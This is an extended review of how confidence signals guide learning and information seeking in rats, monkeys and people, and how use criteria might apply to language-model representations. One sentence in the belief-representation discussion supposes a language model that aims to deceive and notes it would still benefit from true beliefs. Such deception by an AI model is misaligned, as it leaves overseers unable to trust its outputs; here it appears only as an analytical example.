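The ideal learner could choose at random and still learn correctly, provided it remembered the evidence and found out the right answer, so it does not need to evaluate its own choice. It needs the probability it gave to the right answer, which equals its confidence if it chose correctly and one minus its confidence if it did not. Learning that depends on confidence therefore does not prove that an animal monitors its own decisions.

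### Confidence in a choice and confidence in an estimate

The ideal rule contains two quantities that people might both call confidence. The factor ξ reflects confidence in a choice and determines how surprising the outcome is. The matrix Σ reflects uncertainty about what the learner has learned. Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs (2016), in *Confidence and certainty*, argue that there are computational reasons to distinguish confidence from certainty.

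Meyniel and colleagues describe the second quantity as a weight on new evidence. When a learner combines an old estimate with a new observation, it should weight each by its precision, which is the inverse of its variance. For bell-shaped uncertainty, the best learning rate is

(precision of the observation) / (precision of the old estimate + precision of the observation)

Suppose a person thinks an option is worth 10 points and then receives 12. If the old estimate and the observation both have a precision of 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and the new estimate is 11. If the old estimate has a precision of 9 and the observation still has a precision of 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the new estimate is 10.2.

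People can report this kind of confidence. Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene (2015), in *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning*, asked people to estimate how likely one picture or sound was to follow another, while these probabilities kept changing. Participants rated their confidence in each estimate, rather than in a choice between left and right, and the ratings accurately tracked how likely the estimates were to be correct.

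The two kinds of confidence affect learning differently. Suppose a correct choice is worth 1 and a learner already values it at 1. A new learner has a learning rate of 0.5 and an experienced one 0.1. The table shows how much one outcome changes the learned value.

| Learner | Confidence in the choice | After a reward | After no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.55 | +0.225 | −0.275 |
| New | 0.95 | +0.025 | −0.475 |
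| Experienced | 0.55 | +0.045 | −0.055 |
| Experienced | 0.95 | +0.005 | −0.095 |

Greater confidence in the choice reduces learning from success and increases learning from failure, while greater confidence in the estimate reduces learning from both. An experimenter who looked only at rewarded trials could therefore mistake one kind of confidence for the other.

This is unlikely to have happened in the six datasets, although behavior after errors was too variable to settle the question. Confidence in an estimate builds up over many trials, while difficulty varied at random from one trial to the next, so the subjects should have been about equally sure of their estimates after easy and hard successes. After months of practice, their learning rates should have fallen close to zero if they had treated the task as fixed. They kept adjusting, which suggests that they behaved as if the task might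 still change.

### Learning to see without feedback

Except in the estimation task, the learners described so far in this section find out whether they were right, but people often have to learn without this feedback. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* gives the example of a radiologist who sees a possible tumor in an image and can be certain only after surgery.

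*Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* (Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues, 2016) tested whether confidence could replace feedback. In a brain scanner, 29 women judged whether faint striped patches, each shown in visual noise for a tenth of a second, were tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. They rated their confidence before answering and were never told whether they were right. Each woman trained with tilts around either a vertical or a horizontal axis.

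They improved anyway, with the contrast they needed to get about 80% of answers right falling from 8.6% to 7.7% during training. In tests before and after training, they improved on the trained axis but not on the other one, and the difference was still detectable ten weeks later.

In the model, the learner compares its confidence c on each trial with a running average c̄ of its past confidence. The difference is a confidence prediction error, which changes the connections from the units that detect each orientation to the unit for the chosen answer:

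δ = c − c̄

c̄ ← c̄ + α_c δ

w ← w + α_w δ E A

Here w is the strength of a connection, E is the activity of the detector, A is the activity of the unit for the chosen answer, and the two α terms are learning rates. If average confidence is 0.6, a choice strengthens the connections that produced it when its confidence is 0.8 and weakens them when its confidence is 0.4.

In learning without external reward, high confidence acts as the reward. This is nearly the opposite of its role in learning with reward, where it makes a reward less surprising and so reduces what the animal learns from it.

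Brain scans supported the model. Activity in the ventral striatum varied with expected confidence at the start of a trial, and with the confidence prediction error after the patch appeared. Activity in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons, also varied with this error. Differences in the strength of the visual signal did not explain these results.

The evidence that the signal caused learning is weaker. Women with a stronger signal in the left ventral striatum improved more, but the correlation was modest (0.40), and on the right side it was smaller (0.27) and not statistically significant. Seeing the same orientations repeatedly might have been enough to improve their performance. *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* lists mere exposure as a possible reason people improve without feedback. The lack of improvement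 on the other axis rules out general practice as the explanation, but it does not rule out repeated exposure.

In the mouse experiments, the early dopamine activation that Lak and colleagues tried did not change later choices, which also gives some reason for caution about the idea that confidence teaches through dopamine before any outcome. But those mice already knew the task and received feedback soon afterwards, so an early signal might still matter to someone who is learning to see and gets no other feedback.

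### Learning values without feedback

In *The value of confidence*, Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022) asked whether confidence also changes how much people think an option is worth. The 64 participants each completed 11 blocks. In each block, they learned the values of five new pictures by choosing between two at a time, and they rated their confidence. At first, a scratch card showed them the payoff of each choice. For the next 5 to 15 trials, the card stayed covered, although they knew they would receive the money later. Then the feedback returned.

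The researchers proposed that when the card is covered, the value v of the chosen picture changes by

v ← v + γ(c − c̄)

where γ sets how strongly confidence affects value. Choosing a picture with more confidence than usual makes it seem more valuable, and choosing it with less makes it seem less valuable.

While the cards were covered, people became more confident but no more accurate. Their choices between the same two pictures also tended to become more consistent, though this fell just short of statistical significance. Confidence rose more for the more valuable pictures. But people's direct ratings of the pictures' values, taken before and after the covered trials, did not show the predicted widening of the gap between good and bad pictures.

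The confidence model explained people's choices better than models in which values stayed fixed, fell, or rose by the same amount with every choice, and better than one in which people simply tended to repeat their earlier choices. People who learned faster from money were also more influenced by confidence (correlation 0.52), as one would expect if both kinds of learning share a mechanism.

This is reasonable evidence that something changes without feedback, but weaker evidence for this particular rule. The best model predicted a slight rise in accuracy, which did not occur, and its other predictions were similar to those of the closest competing models. Ptasczynski and colleagues acknowledge that their support for the model comes mainly from the statistical comparison. They also suggest that strengthening existing preferences might keep them from being forgotten, or that the effect might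 be a by-product of a mechanism that is useful elsewhere.

### When a learner is confident and wrong

Neither update rule takes into account whether the choice was correct, so the rules help only if confident choices are usually right. Suppose a learner is right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.75 when right and 0.60 when wrong. Its average confidence across all choices is 0.72, so a typical correct choice produces an error of +0.03 and a typical wrong one produces −0.12. On balance, the learner strengthens correct responses and weakens wrong ones.

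This works when mistakes come from random noise, because such mistakes tend to carry low confidence, but it fails when the learner has a mistaken rule. Suppose a rat that gets no feedback puts the boundary at 60% odor A instead of 50%, and the noise in its readings is 10 points. If it reads a 51:49 mixture accurately, it goes to the wrong port with a confidence of 0.82. Since this is above its average of 0.72, it becomes *more* likely to repeat the mistake. The rat could discover the error from the presence or absence of water, but not from its confidence, which depends on the same mistaken boundary. Training a language model on its own confidence carries a similar risk.

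Values can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a person values picture A at 6 and picture B at 5, although B is better. She chooses A with a confidence of 0.7, her average confidence is 0.6, and γ is 5. The value of A rises to 6.5, which makes her more confident the next time she chooses it. If she kept a separate average for A, that average would catch up with her confidence and the updates would shrink. But in the model that fitted best, people keep a single average for all pictures, so A can keep gaining value as long as she chooses it with more confidence than her average.

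People whose confidence better separates their right answers from their wrong ones should therefore be better at teaching themselves. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* found this link in people learning which cues predicted which stimuli.

The closest evidence for the failure is that people with covered scratch cards became more confident but not more accurate. Some of this extra confidence seemed to last after feedback returned. Confidence then averaged 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 in blocks without covered trials, although the reported p-value of 0.032 appears to come from a one-sided test. But accuracy did not fall, and the researchers did not test whether people became more attached to wrong preferences specifically. The six datasets from rats, mice and people can't be used to test this either, because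 the subjects always received feedback.

*Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* (2019) found that people underestimated their overall performance on a task when they received no feedback, so a lack of feedback does not always make people overconfident. People might become surer of individual answers while underrating themselves overall, because judging a whole task is different from judging one choice.

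Even when feedback returns, it may not correct a confident mistake if the learner thinks the feedback is unreliable. Suppose feedback is wrong 10% of the time, and a learner with a confidence of 0.99 is told that its choice was incorrect. If that confidence is accurate, there is a 92% chance that the feedback is wrong. At a confidence of 0.6, the chance is only 14%. Drugowitsch and colleagues show that an ideal learner in this situation should learn almost nothing when told that a very confident choice was wrong. An overconfident learner that did the same would also ignore accurate corrections.

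A variation on the scratch-card experiment could test for this directly. Experimenters could use misleading early payoffs to make people prefer the worse of two pictures, vary the number of covered trials, and count how many accurate payoffs it takes to reverse the preference. If confidence reinforces mistakes, people should need more payoffs after a longer period without feedback, especially if they were initially confident in the wrong picture.

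## How confidence guides the search for information

A learner who doubts an answer and gets no feedback can sometimes gather more evidence before committing to it. A radiologist, for example, can order another scan. But more evidence takes time, effort or money to get, so the learner has to judge whether it is worth having.

### When another look is worth the cost

Let C be the decider's confidence in its current answer and A the accuracy it expects after one more sample of evidence. Let R be how much better a correct answer is than a wrong one, and k the cost of the sample. The decider should seek the sample when

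(A − C) × R > k

Suppose the reward for a correct choice, R, is 1, and each sample subtracts k = 0.1 from the total. A sample that raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.85 adds 0.25 to the expected reward, so it is worth taking. A sample that raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only 0.05, which is less than k, so taking it would be a net loss.

Confident deciders usually gain less from another sample because a sample helps only if it can change the answer. Suppose the sample is a hint that is right 85% of the time. Someone with a confidence of 0.60 should follow the hint even when it contradicts their answer, and will then be right 85% of the time. For someone with a confidence of 0.90, a contrary hint lowers the odds of being right from 9 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. The original answer is still more likely to be right, so the hint is worthless. If a hint is worth taking only when it raises the chance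 of being right by more than 0.1, this one is worth taking only when confidence is below 0.75. Most real evidence varies in strength, and a strong enough sample can overturn even a confident answer, so another look might still raise accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95.

The decision to look again depends on the expected benefit as well as on confidence. If a picture is so faint that a second look would raise accuracy only from 0.55 to 0.60, the decider should guess despite having low confidence. The rule also covers only the next sample, and several weak samples may be worth taking together even if no single one is.

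Overconfidence makes people seek too little information. Someone who is right 60% of the time but has a confidence of 0.80 expects the hint to add only 0.05, so they turn it down, although it would add 0.25.

### Apes and monkeys that look before choosing

The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an early test with a chimpanzee named Sarah, who chose between rewards in two opaque containers. She could peek into one first and tended to do so when she was unsure which held the better reward.

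In most later studies, an experimenter hid food in one of several tubes, either in full view of the animal or behind a screen. The animal could choose only one tube, but it could bend down and look inside before choosing. When three chimpanzees and three orangutans faced two tubes, they looked more often if the screen had blocked their view. On those trials they found the food 83% of the time when they looked and 45% when they did not. Children aged two and a half behaved similarly when the reward was a sticker.

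*Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* describes a version in which rhesus monkeys chose among four tubes. Most of the monkeys chose without looking into the tubes if they had watched the experimenter hide the food, and often looked first if they had not. This fits the rule, because looking raises accuracy from 0.25 to nearly 1 for a monkey that did not see the food being hidden, but adds almost nothing for one that remembers the right tube.

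But an animal could behave this way without judging what it knows. It might have a general habit of searching whenever it can't see food. Some of the looking does seem habitual. When 11 chimpanzees faced three tubes, those that looked would often go on checking after their first look had shown them the food.

Response conflict is another explanation. An animal that sees food go into the left tube has a strong urge to reach left, which overrides any urge to look. If it has seen nothing, it has no stronger urge to reach for one tube than another, so it looks by default. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* notes that some researchers explain selective searching as a simple response to uncertainty.

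One way to reduce response conflict is to use a task that doesn't involve reaching for food. *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools* describes an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees had to name a food away from where it was hidden. They were more likely to check the container first when they could not have known what was in it. Reaching towards food could not have competed with looking, because the correct response was a name.

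The same paper concedes that response conflict could explain more of the behavior when animals have to find food by its location. But one chimpanzee, Sherman, sometimes ruled out the other locations and chose one where he had seen no food. The strength of his urge to reach for visible food can't explain those choices.

An animal tested hundreds of times may also learn through training when looking helps. In *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, Rosati and Santos gave each of 120 monkeys a single decision. Monkeys that had not seen where the food went tended to go to a central spot where they could see into both hiding places. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Monkeys Know When They Don’t Know Something?* describes a control with a single tube that had no opening at the center. Monkeys rarely approached the center of this tube, even when they had not seen which end the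 food went into. If they had a habit of approaching the middle when they didn't know where the food was, they would have done so here too, so they seem to have been sensitive to whether looking would help.

If animals follow the rule, they should also look more when more is at stake. Suppose an ape has watched the experimenter hide food and is 0.95 confident that it remembers where. A look that makes it certain is worth 0.05 if the food is worth 1, and 0.15 if the food is worth 3. If looking is worthwhile only when it gains more than 0.1, the ape should check only for the better food. In *Do apes know that they could be wrong*, Call (2010) found that 26 great apes were more likely to check when the stakes were high, although they were already very accurate when they had seen the food hidden. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024), cost and stakes also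 influenced how wild monkeys searched. A simpler explanation is that animals are keener to look at food they like.

The capuchin paper proposes that researchers also test whether an animal's search suits the particular information it is missing. An animal that only feels uncertain might look anywhere, while one that knows which information it lacks should look where it can find the answer.

These controls make it unlikely that fixed habits explain all the looking. They provide less evidence about decision confidence, because the experimenter has determined in advance whether the animal knows where the food is, and the animal looks into a tube before it chooses. As with opting out, there is no first answer to score. An experimenter can fix this by asking for an answer before offering another look.

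### Lowering confidence without lowering accuracy

People who are less confident are usually less accurate, so either low confidence or low accuracy could be why they seek more information. To separate the two explanations, Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, made judgments difficult in two ways, using either weak or variable evidence. In a color task of this kind, people judge whether eight shapes are redder or bluer on average. The evidence is weak when the shapes have similar colors that average close to the boundary between red and blue, and variable when the colors differ widely but have a clearer average.

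The researchers balanced the two kinds of evidence so that people were equally accurate with both. But people were less confident when the evidence was variable, and more likely to ask for more information. This pattern appeared in the first experiment, which had 20 participants, and in a preregistered replication with 50.

This means accuracy can't explain why people sought more information. But the researchers changed confidence by changing the stimulus, and a jumble of colors might make people want another look for reasons other than low confidence. For example, they might expect a second look to help more with a jumble, which would raise A in the rule without lowering C.

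A follow-up study strengthens this concern. Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, tested 17 people on the color task and analyzed 15, excluding two who performed at chance. The shapes appeared for a fifth of a second, and participants quickly chose red or blue. On three-quarters of trials, they could then give up one point to see an easier version before giving a final answer. A correct final answer earned five points and a wrong one lost five, so a second look was worth the point if it raised accuracy by more than 0.1, as in the worked example.

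Participants again looked more often when the colors were variable, although they made no more errors. This time, their confidence ratings did not differ between the two conditions. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference, and the ratings came from separate trials on which participants could not look again.

In the follow-up, average confidence also helped predict how often people looked again across all the conditions, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy, response time and the two properties of the colors. One person looked again on 2% of trials and another on 94%. Neither average confidence nor accuracy explained this variation between people, so they may have differed in how much they minded the cost of looking again or how much they expected to gain.

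### A brain response after the decision

Desender and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp to find out when the brain carried information about confidence that was related to seeking information. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts patterns of activity, to tell high-confidence trials from low-confidence ones, using only trials without the option to look again in which both answers were correct. They then applied the classifier to trials with the option.

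The classifier predicted whether people would look again, using activity from about 0.35 to 0.7 seconds after their first answer. It could not do so from activity before the answer. The predictive signal resembled the error positivity, a voltage change over the middle and back of the head that researchers associate with judging one's own errors.

The classifier can't have learned to detect preparation for seeking information, because people could not seek it on the training trials. It also wasn't just detecting difficult stimuli, since it still worked after the researchers removed the effects of the colors' average and variability from the recordings, and a classifier trained on difficulty did not reliably predict seeking.

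The researchers conclude that neural indices of confidence are "functionally involved" in seeking information, but the experiment does not establish this because they did not change the signal. Alertness could explain the link between the signal and seeking, just as it could explain why the rat neurons predicted both waiting and later choices.

### Making the answer harder to give

Loretani, Bédé and colleagues (2026), in *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions*, tried to influence confidence without changing what people saw. An earlier study had found that people are more confident, but no more accurate, after making precise movements. In each trial of the 2026 study, the 24 participants saw a striped patch for a twentieth of a second and reported whether it was vertical or horizontal by moving a mouse into a circle. The circle was either large or so small that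 they had to move precisely. They then decided whether to see the patch again.

If people use this confidence to decide whether to look again, they should look again less often after aiming for a small circle. They looked again on 46% of small-circle trials and 53% of large-circle trials. Circle size had no clear overall effect on accuracy, although people were less accurate with small circles at one of the three screen positions.

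Participants also looked again more often after wrong answers (60%) than after correct ones (46%). Difficulty can't explain this gap, because each participant saw patches of the same contrast throughout. Nor could it explain why rats in the odor task waited less after wrong choices about the same mixture. On trials where participants looked again, their accuracy rose from 61% to 74%.

The effect of circle size is harder to interpret. The researchers did not ask for confidence ratings, so they inferred from the earlier study that small circles had raised confidence. People may instead have looked less after small circles because they wanted to finish the trial after making a careful movement. The percentages for the two circle sizes are also adjusted for how long the movement took. Small circles led to slower movements, and slower movements went with more looking, so the unadjusted difference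 is probably smaller.

Recent learning can also affect whether people seek more information. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people diagnosing diseases were less likely to ask for more information after brief exposure to relevant knowledge than after no exposure or longer study. The researchers link brief exposure to overconfidence, and the rule predicts that people who overestimate their chance of being right will seek less information. However, the exposure changed what people knew as well as how sure they felt.

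### When less confident people don't seek more

If low confidence leads people to seek information, people who are generally less confident might seek more of it. Mohr, Ince and Benwell (2024), in *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing*, tested this with 908 people, who judged which of two boxes contained more dots, rated their confidence, and could then choose to see the boxes again. A correct final answer was worth 100 points more than a wrong one. Another look took 5 points off their score in some blocks and 20 in others, so it was worthwhile only if it raised accuracy by more than 0.05 or 0.20, respectively.

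Participants looked again more often when they were less confident and when they gave up little by looking. But those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression did not look again more often than others, even though they were less confident, and they were just as accurate. Participants with more compulsive symptoms and intrusive thoughts were more confident despite being less accurate, but they did not look again less often.

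Mohr and colleagues suggest that anxious and depressed people may expect another look to do little good, which would lower A along with C. They also suggest that depression may reduce the motivation to become more certain. People may also use the rating scale differently, so that one person's 3 out of 6 reflects the same chance of being right as another's 4. Their ratings would then differ even though the confidence that guides seeking was the same. The incentives were also weak, since the only prize for points was £20 for the top scorer.

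Older people sought information more often than younger people. Their first answers were less accurate and less confident, but their final answers were about as accurate. Their lower initial accuracy did not fully explain why they sought more, since they also looked again more often when their first answer was right. On individual trials, confidence did not have a reliably stronger influence on whether they sought information than it did for younger people. They seem to have been more willing to look again in general.

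Personality may also matter. *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* used a similar task with dots and found that more dogmatic people searched for less information when uncertain. The task did not involve politics or any other subject they might have had strong opinions about.

### Choosing an option to learn about it

In these experiments, people answer and then decide whether to look again. Outside the laboratory, people can often get information only by choosing, as when they try a new restaurant. *Controllability boosts neural and cognitive signatures of changes-of-mind in uncertain environments* (Rouault, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) compared choices that controlled what people saw next with choices that did not. The 33 participants in the main analysis saw short sequences of tilted bars from one of two categories. In one condition, they reported which category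 the bars came from. In the other, they chose an action that drew bars from one category, and the link between actions and categories sometimes switched without warning.

People with control changed their choice less often than people without it (22% of trials against 32%), although the evidence was closely matched. When they did change, they were less confident than people without control but more likely to stay with the new choice on the next trial (73% against 59%).

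This behavior makes sense if people sometimes choose an option to learn about it, since they would then have good reason to stay with it for a while even if they doubted it was the right one. But people with control were also slower to change in general, and a computer model that fitted their choices treated them as expecting fewer switches. This expectation could explain some of their persistence after a change, although the model did not fully predict how much evidence they needed before changing back.

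In both conditions, people were more likely to stay with a new choice if they had made it with high confidence. Rouault and colleagues say this suggests a causal role for confidence, but acknowledge that they did not manipulate it.

### Wanting to know what reward is coming

An animal may also seek information because it is uncertain about a reward, even when it has no doubt about its own choice. In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let monkeys choose between two targets. One led to a cue that showed whether the coming drink of water would be large or small, and the other led to a cue that did not. The choice did not affect the amount of water, but the monkeys preferred to know in advance. Dopamine neurons that responded to the expected amount of water also responded to the prospect of this information.

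Such information is worthless by the rule at the start of this section, because it can't change what the monkeys do or how much they drink. They should not give up anything to get it. Their preference therefore needs another explanation. They may find it rewarding to know, or unpleasant to wait without knowing. The preference is not evidence that they doubted a decision, because the choice between the targets had no wrong answer.

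An experiment could separate the two kinds of uncertainty by varying both how hard a judgment is and how often a correct answer is rewarded. On a hard trial where correct answers are always rewarded, an animal should want another look at the stimulus. On an easy trial where correct answers are rewarded only half the time, another look is useless, but the animal might still want to learn early whether it will be rewarded. A neuron that carries decision confidence should respond differently on these two trials, while one that responds to any uncertainty about reward might respond similarly on both.

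### Changing the signal directly

Ilya Monosov's group later found neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex and the basal ganglia (which include the striatum) whose activity predicts when a monkey will learn about an uncertain reward. When the researchers disrupted this network with drugs, the monkeys became less motivated to seek the information. This is causal evidence that the network contributes to information seeking, but the monkeys were uncertain about a coming reward, not about whether they had chosen correctly.

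No published experiment seems to have directly changed a neural signal of decision confidence and measured the effect on information seeking. Variable colors and small targets may change confidence, but they can also affect seeking in other ways, and the scalp recordings show only a correlation.

The rat odor task could be adapted to fill this gap. After choosing a port, a rat could give up a little of its water for another sniff and a chance to change its answer. Experimenters would silence the orbitofrontal cortex on some trials, after the first choice but before the rat decided whether to sniff again. If information seeking depends on confidence signals there, silencing the region should reduce the rat's tendency to sniff again more often after wrong choices than after correct choices about the same mixture. As with opt-outs, a change in the total number of extra sniffs would be weaker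 evidence.

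## Should a signal count as confidence only if something uses it?

Some researchers studying the confidence signals described so far found activity that revealed whether a choice was right. Others silenced a brain region and changed how long an animal waited or what it learned. Anyone who wants to reserve the word "confidence" for signals that a system uses has to say which of these results is enough to show use.

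### Four grades of use

The evidence for use comes in four grades:

- A signal is **decodable** if an experimenter can read from it how likely a choice is to be correct.
- It is **predictive** if it also varies with what the animal does about its choice, such as waiting or opting out, when the stimulus stays the same.
- It is **causal** if changing it changes that behavior but leaves the accuracy of the first-order decision alone.
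- It is **shared** if several different behaviors draw on it.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, studied monkeys that judged moving dots. Shortly before a monkey reported its choice, the researchers could decode whether the choice was right from neurons in the lateral intraparietal area. They showed that a brain could use this information to produce the patterns of confidence seen in people.

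In Kiani and Shadlen's earlier recordings from the same area, firing helped predict whether a monkey would take the sure bet, so this signal reaches the predictive grade. Desender and colleagues recorded a brain response that also reaches this grade, because it predicted whether people would look again.

Lak and colleagues found that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted confidence-guided waiting but left odor choices intact, which is causal evidence that this kind of waiting depends on the region. The pulvinar may play a similar causal role in opting out, although silencing it may only have made monkeys more cautious.

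So far, the evidence that different behaviors share a confidence signal is only predictive. Masset and colleagues found single neurons whose firing predicted both waiting and later changes of strategy, but nobody seems to have altered one confidence signal and shown that two behaviors change as a result. The closest evidence comes from experiments on the anterior cingulate, where disruption affected waiting in rats and inferences about a rule change in monkeys. But these were separate experiments in different species, and they may have disrupted different signals.

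The causal grade includes a condition about accuracy because a drug that blurs an animal's perception will also change its bets. This condition could wrongly rule out a confidence signal in a brain that uses the same neurons for the choice and for confidence. Suppose a running total of evidence favors left by two standard deviations of noise, which gives a confidence of 0.98. An intervention that halves the total lowers confidence to 0.84 and leaves the choice at left, so a single signal can pass the test in principle. But drugs and light rarely scale activity this precisely. If an intervention damages both the choice and the bet, the bet may still depend on the signal.

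### What neuroscientists already ask for

Masset and colleagues require a confidence signal to inform several behaviors, which is close to requiring a shared signal, although they tested whether the signal *predicts* those behaviors. They also require it to come from a statistical computation and, to support metacognition (an animal's monitoring of its own thinking), to arise regardless of the source of the evidence.

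Other neuroscientists ask for causal evidence. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) traces one such standard to Parker and Newsome. Under this standard, before calling some activity a perceptual representation, researchers should show that manipulating it affects perceptual judgments and that preventing it impairs them. The fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, meets this standard because stimulating it makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

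But not all scientists apply this standard. Baker and colleagues sort the ways scientists talk about representations into three levels, according to whether a state carries information, holds it in a form the system could use, or affects what the system does. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster which level they think at and which they publish at. Some said they think about use but publish claims about usable information. Nobody said they publish at a higher level than they think. The poll was small and informal, but it fits the impression that many neuroscientists care about use and settle for weaker claims because causal experiments are hard.

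### Why use might settle what a signal is about

Philosophers have a more general reason to care about use, which is that correlation alone can't settle what neural activity is about. Activity that rises after a rat has probably chosen correctly also tends to rise with the purity of the odor and the chance of water, so it could be about any of the three.

In the standard example, part of a frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and triggers a snap of the tongue. That activity correlates with flies and any other small moving thing, and philosophers still argue about whether it represents food or moving objects.

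Ruth Millikan has argued since the 1980s that what a state represents depends on the system that uses it, which she calls its consumer. The state represents whatever has to be true for the consumer to do the job it exists to do. Snapping feeds the frog only if the moving spot is food, so the state that triggers the snap represents food. Similarly, the mechanism that keeps a rat waiting at the port does its job well only if the rat waits longer after choices that are likely to be right. On her account, the signal that sets the wait therefore represents the chance of being right, even if it also correlates with the purity of the odor.

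Nicholas Shea's account, varitel semantics, starts from what the whole system achieves. According to Harding's (2023) summary in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a component represents a property if it correlates with the property and this correlation helps explain how the system performs a "task function". A task function is a robust behavior that selection or learning has stabilized. Waiting in the odor task seems to qualify as a task function, since the rats learned it over weeks because it brought them water. If orbitofrontal activity correlates with being right, and this correlation helps explain why the rats wait at the right times, the activity represents their chance of being right.

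A signal that nothing uses does not represent confidence on either account. It has no consumer whose function could give it content, and its correlation with accuracy does not help explain how well the system performs. History also matters on both accounts, so a signal that affected waiting only once, by accident, would not yet represent anything.

### Use conditions for language models

Harding adapts these ideas to language models. She proposes that a pattern of activity in a network represents a property if it meets three criteria:

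- **Information**: the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use**: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation**: the activity could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

She does not offer these as necessary and sufficient conditions. They are building blocks that different theories can develop in their own ways.

Her test for Use works by erasing information. The experimenter trains several probes, small programs that read the property from the network's activity. The probes stand in for the ways in which later parts of the network might read it, so they should be simple, and often linear. The experimenter then alters the activity so that every successful probe becomes less certain about the property. If h is the original activity, a(h) the altered activity, g a probe and H the entropy (uncertainty) of its reading, the requirement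 is

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Probes for other properties should give nearly the same readings as before. If the network's output then gets worse in the expected way, the network was using the information.

Altering a signal shows that a model uses it only if the model's output changes in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing information about singular and plural makes the two words equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" a probability of 99%, the intervention probably disturbed something else.

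This definition needs a small change to apply to confidence. If the property is whether an answer is right, a probe that gives the answer a 50% chance of being right is already as uncertain as it can be, so no intervention can make it less certain, as the definition requires. Treating the *level* of confidence as the property solves this, because a probe can be certain that confidence is low, and an intervention can erase that certainty.

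Suppose a model declines 60% of the questions it would get wrong and 10% of those it would get right. If erasing its confidence level makes both rates 30% and leaves its answers unchanged, the model was using confidence to decide when to decline. If the rates instead rise to 80% and 25%, the model still separates the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong about as well as before, and has only become more cautious. The same distinction was used to tell impatience from a loss of confidence in the rats.

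Misrepresentation also works differently for confidence. A model that takes a noun for a verb has misrepresented the word. But a model that assigns a confidence of 0.9 to a wrong answer may not have misrepresented its chance of being right, because one in ten answers at that confidence should be wrong. It has done so only if its answers at that confidence are right much more or less often than 90% of the time.

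*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion from this scheme. It also objects that Harding's criteria tie representation to a particular task, so a finding in one task is weaker evidence about the model in general. This objection applies strongly to confidence, because a signal that affects whether a model declines trivia questions may have no effect when the model writes code. Testing for several uses, as Masset and colleagues recommend, is one way to find out.

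In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for a state in a language model to count as a belief. It should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence does not change the belief. It should be uniform, meaning that the same method of reading it works across subjects such as cities, numbers and plants. Finally, the model should tend to use it to determine its output, in a way appropriate to belief. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

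Herrmann and Levinstein's own work shows why decoding alone is not enough. Earlier researchers had trained probes on statements without negations, and the probes seemed to detect whether a language model took a statement to be true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the new ones.

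To illustrate use, they imagine a model that advises someone going out in the rain. The experimenter shifts the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that state as a belief. But they warn that use is hard to test in general because nobody has a good overall account of how these models decide what to write. A model that aimed to deceive would also do better with true beliefs, but its output would look very different from an honest model's.

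Confidence should be easier to test in this respect, because theory predicts that a confident system will decline to answer less often, gain less from looking at the evidence again, and learn more from failure. These predictions still depend on the model's goals, since a model trained to answer every question might not decline even when its confidence was very low.

### The consciousness indicator

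A related condition appears in research on consciousness. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed indicators of consciousness in AI systems, based on neuroscientific theories. One indicator, HOT-3, comes from higher-order theories, which hold that consciousness depends on a system representing its own mental states.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes HOT-3 as requiring an agent guided by a general system that forms beliefs, selects actions, and updates those beliefs through metacognitive monitoring.

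HOT-3 requires more than use, because the monitoring has to change what the system believes, and those beliefs have to guide its actions. A rat that waits longer when it is more confident shows that confidence affects an action. A monkey that infers a new rule after failing on a choice it was confident about comes closer to HOT-3, because its confidence changes what it believes about the task. Neither result shows that the animal's belief system is general, which HOT-3 also requires.

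The indicator can be more or less demanding, depending on how researchers define its terms. The 2026 paper defines beliefs as representations a language model forms in response to an input, and actions as the model's final outputs. These definitions make the indicator testable but leave out much of what people usually mean by belief and agency. The paper tries to establish only whether language models meet this one indicator, not whether they are conscious.

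### Signals that are idle for the moment

One objection to requiring use is that a signal can be real even when nothing uses it. In Kiani and Shadlen's experiment, the sure bet appeared on only half of the trials. On the others, the monkey had to answer, so its confidence could not affect whether it opted out. It would be strange to conclude that the monkey had confidence only when the sure bet appeared.

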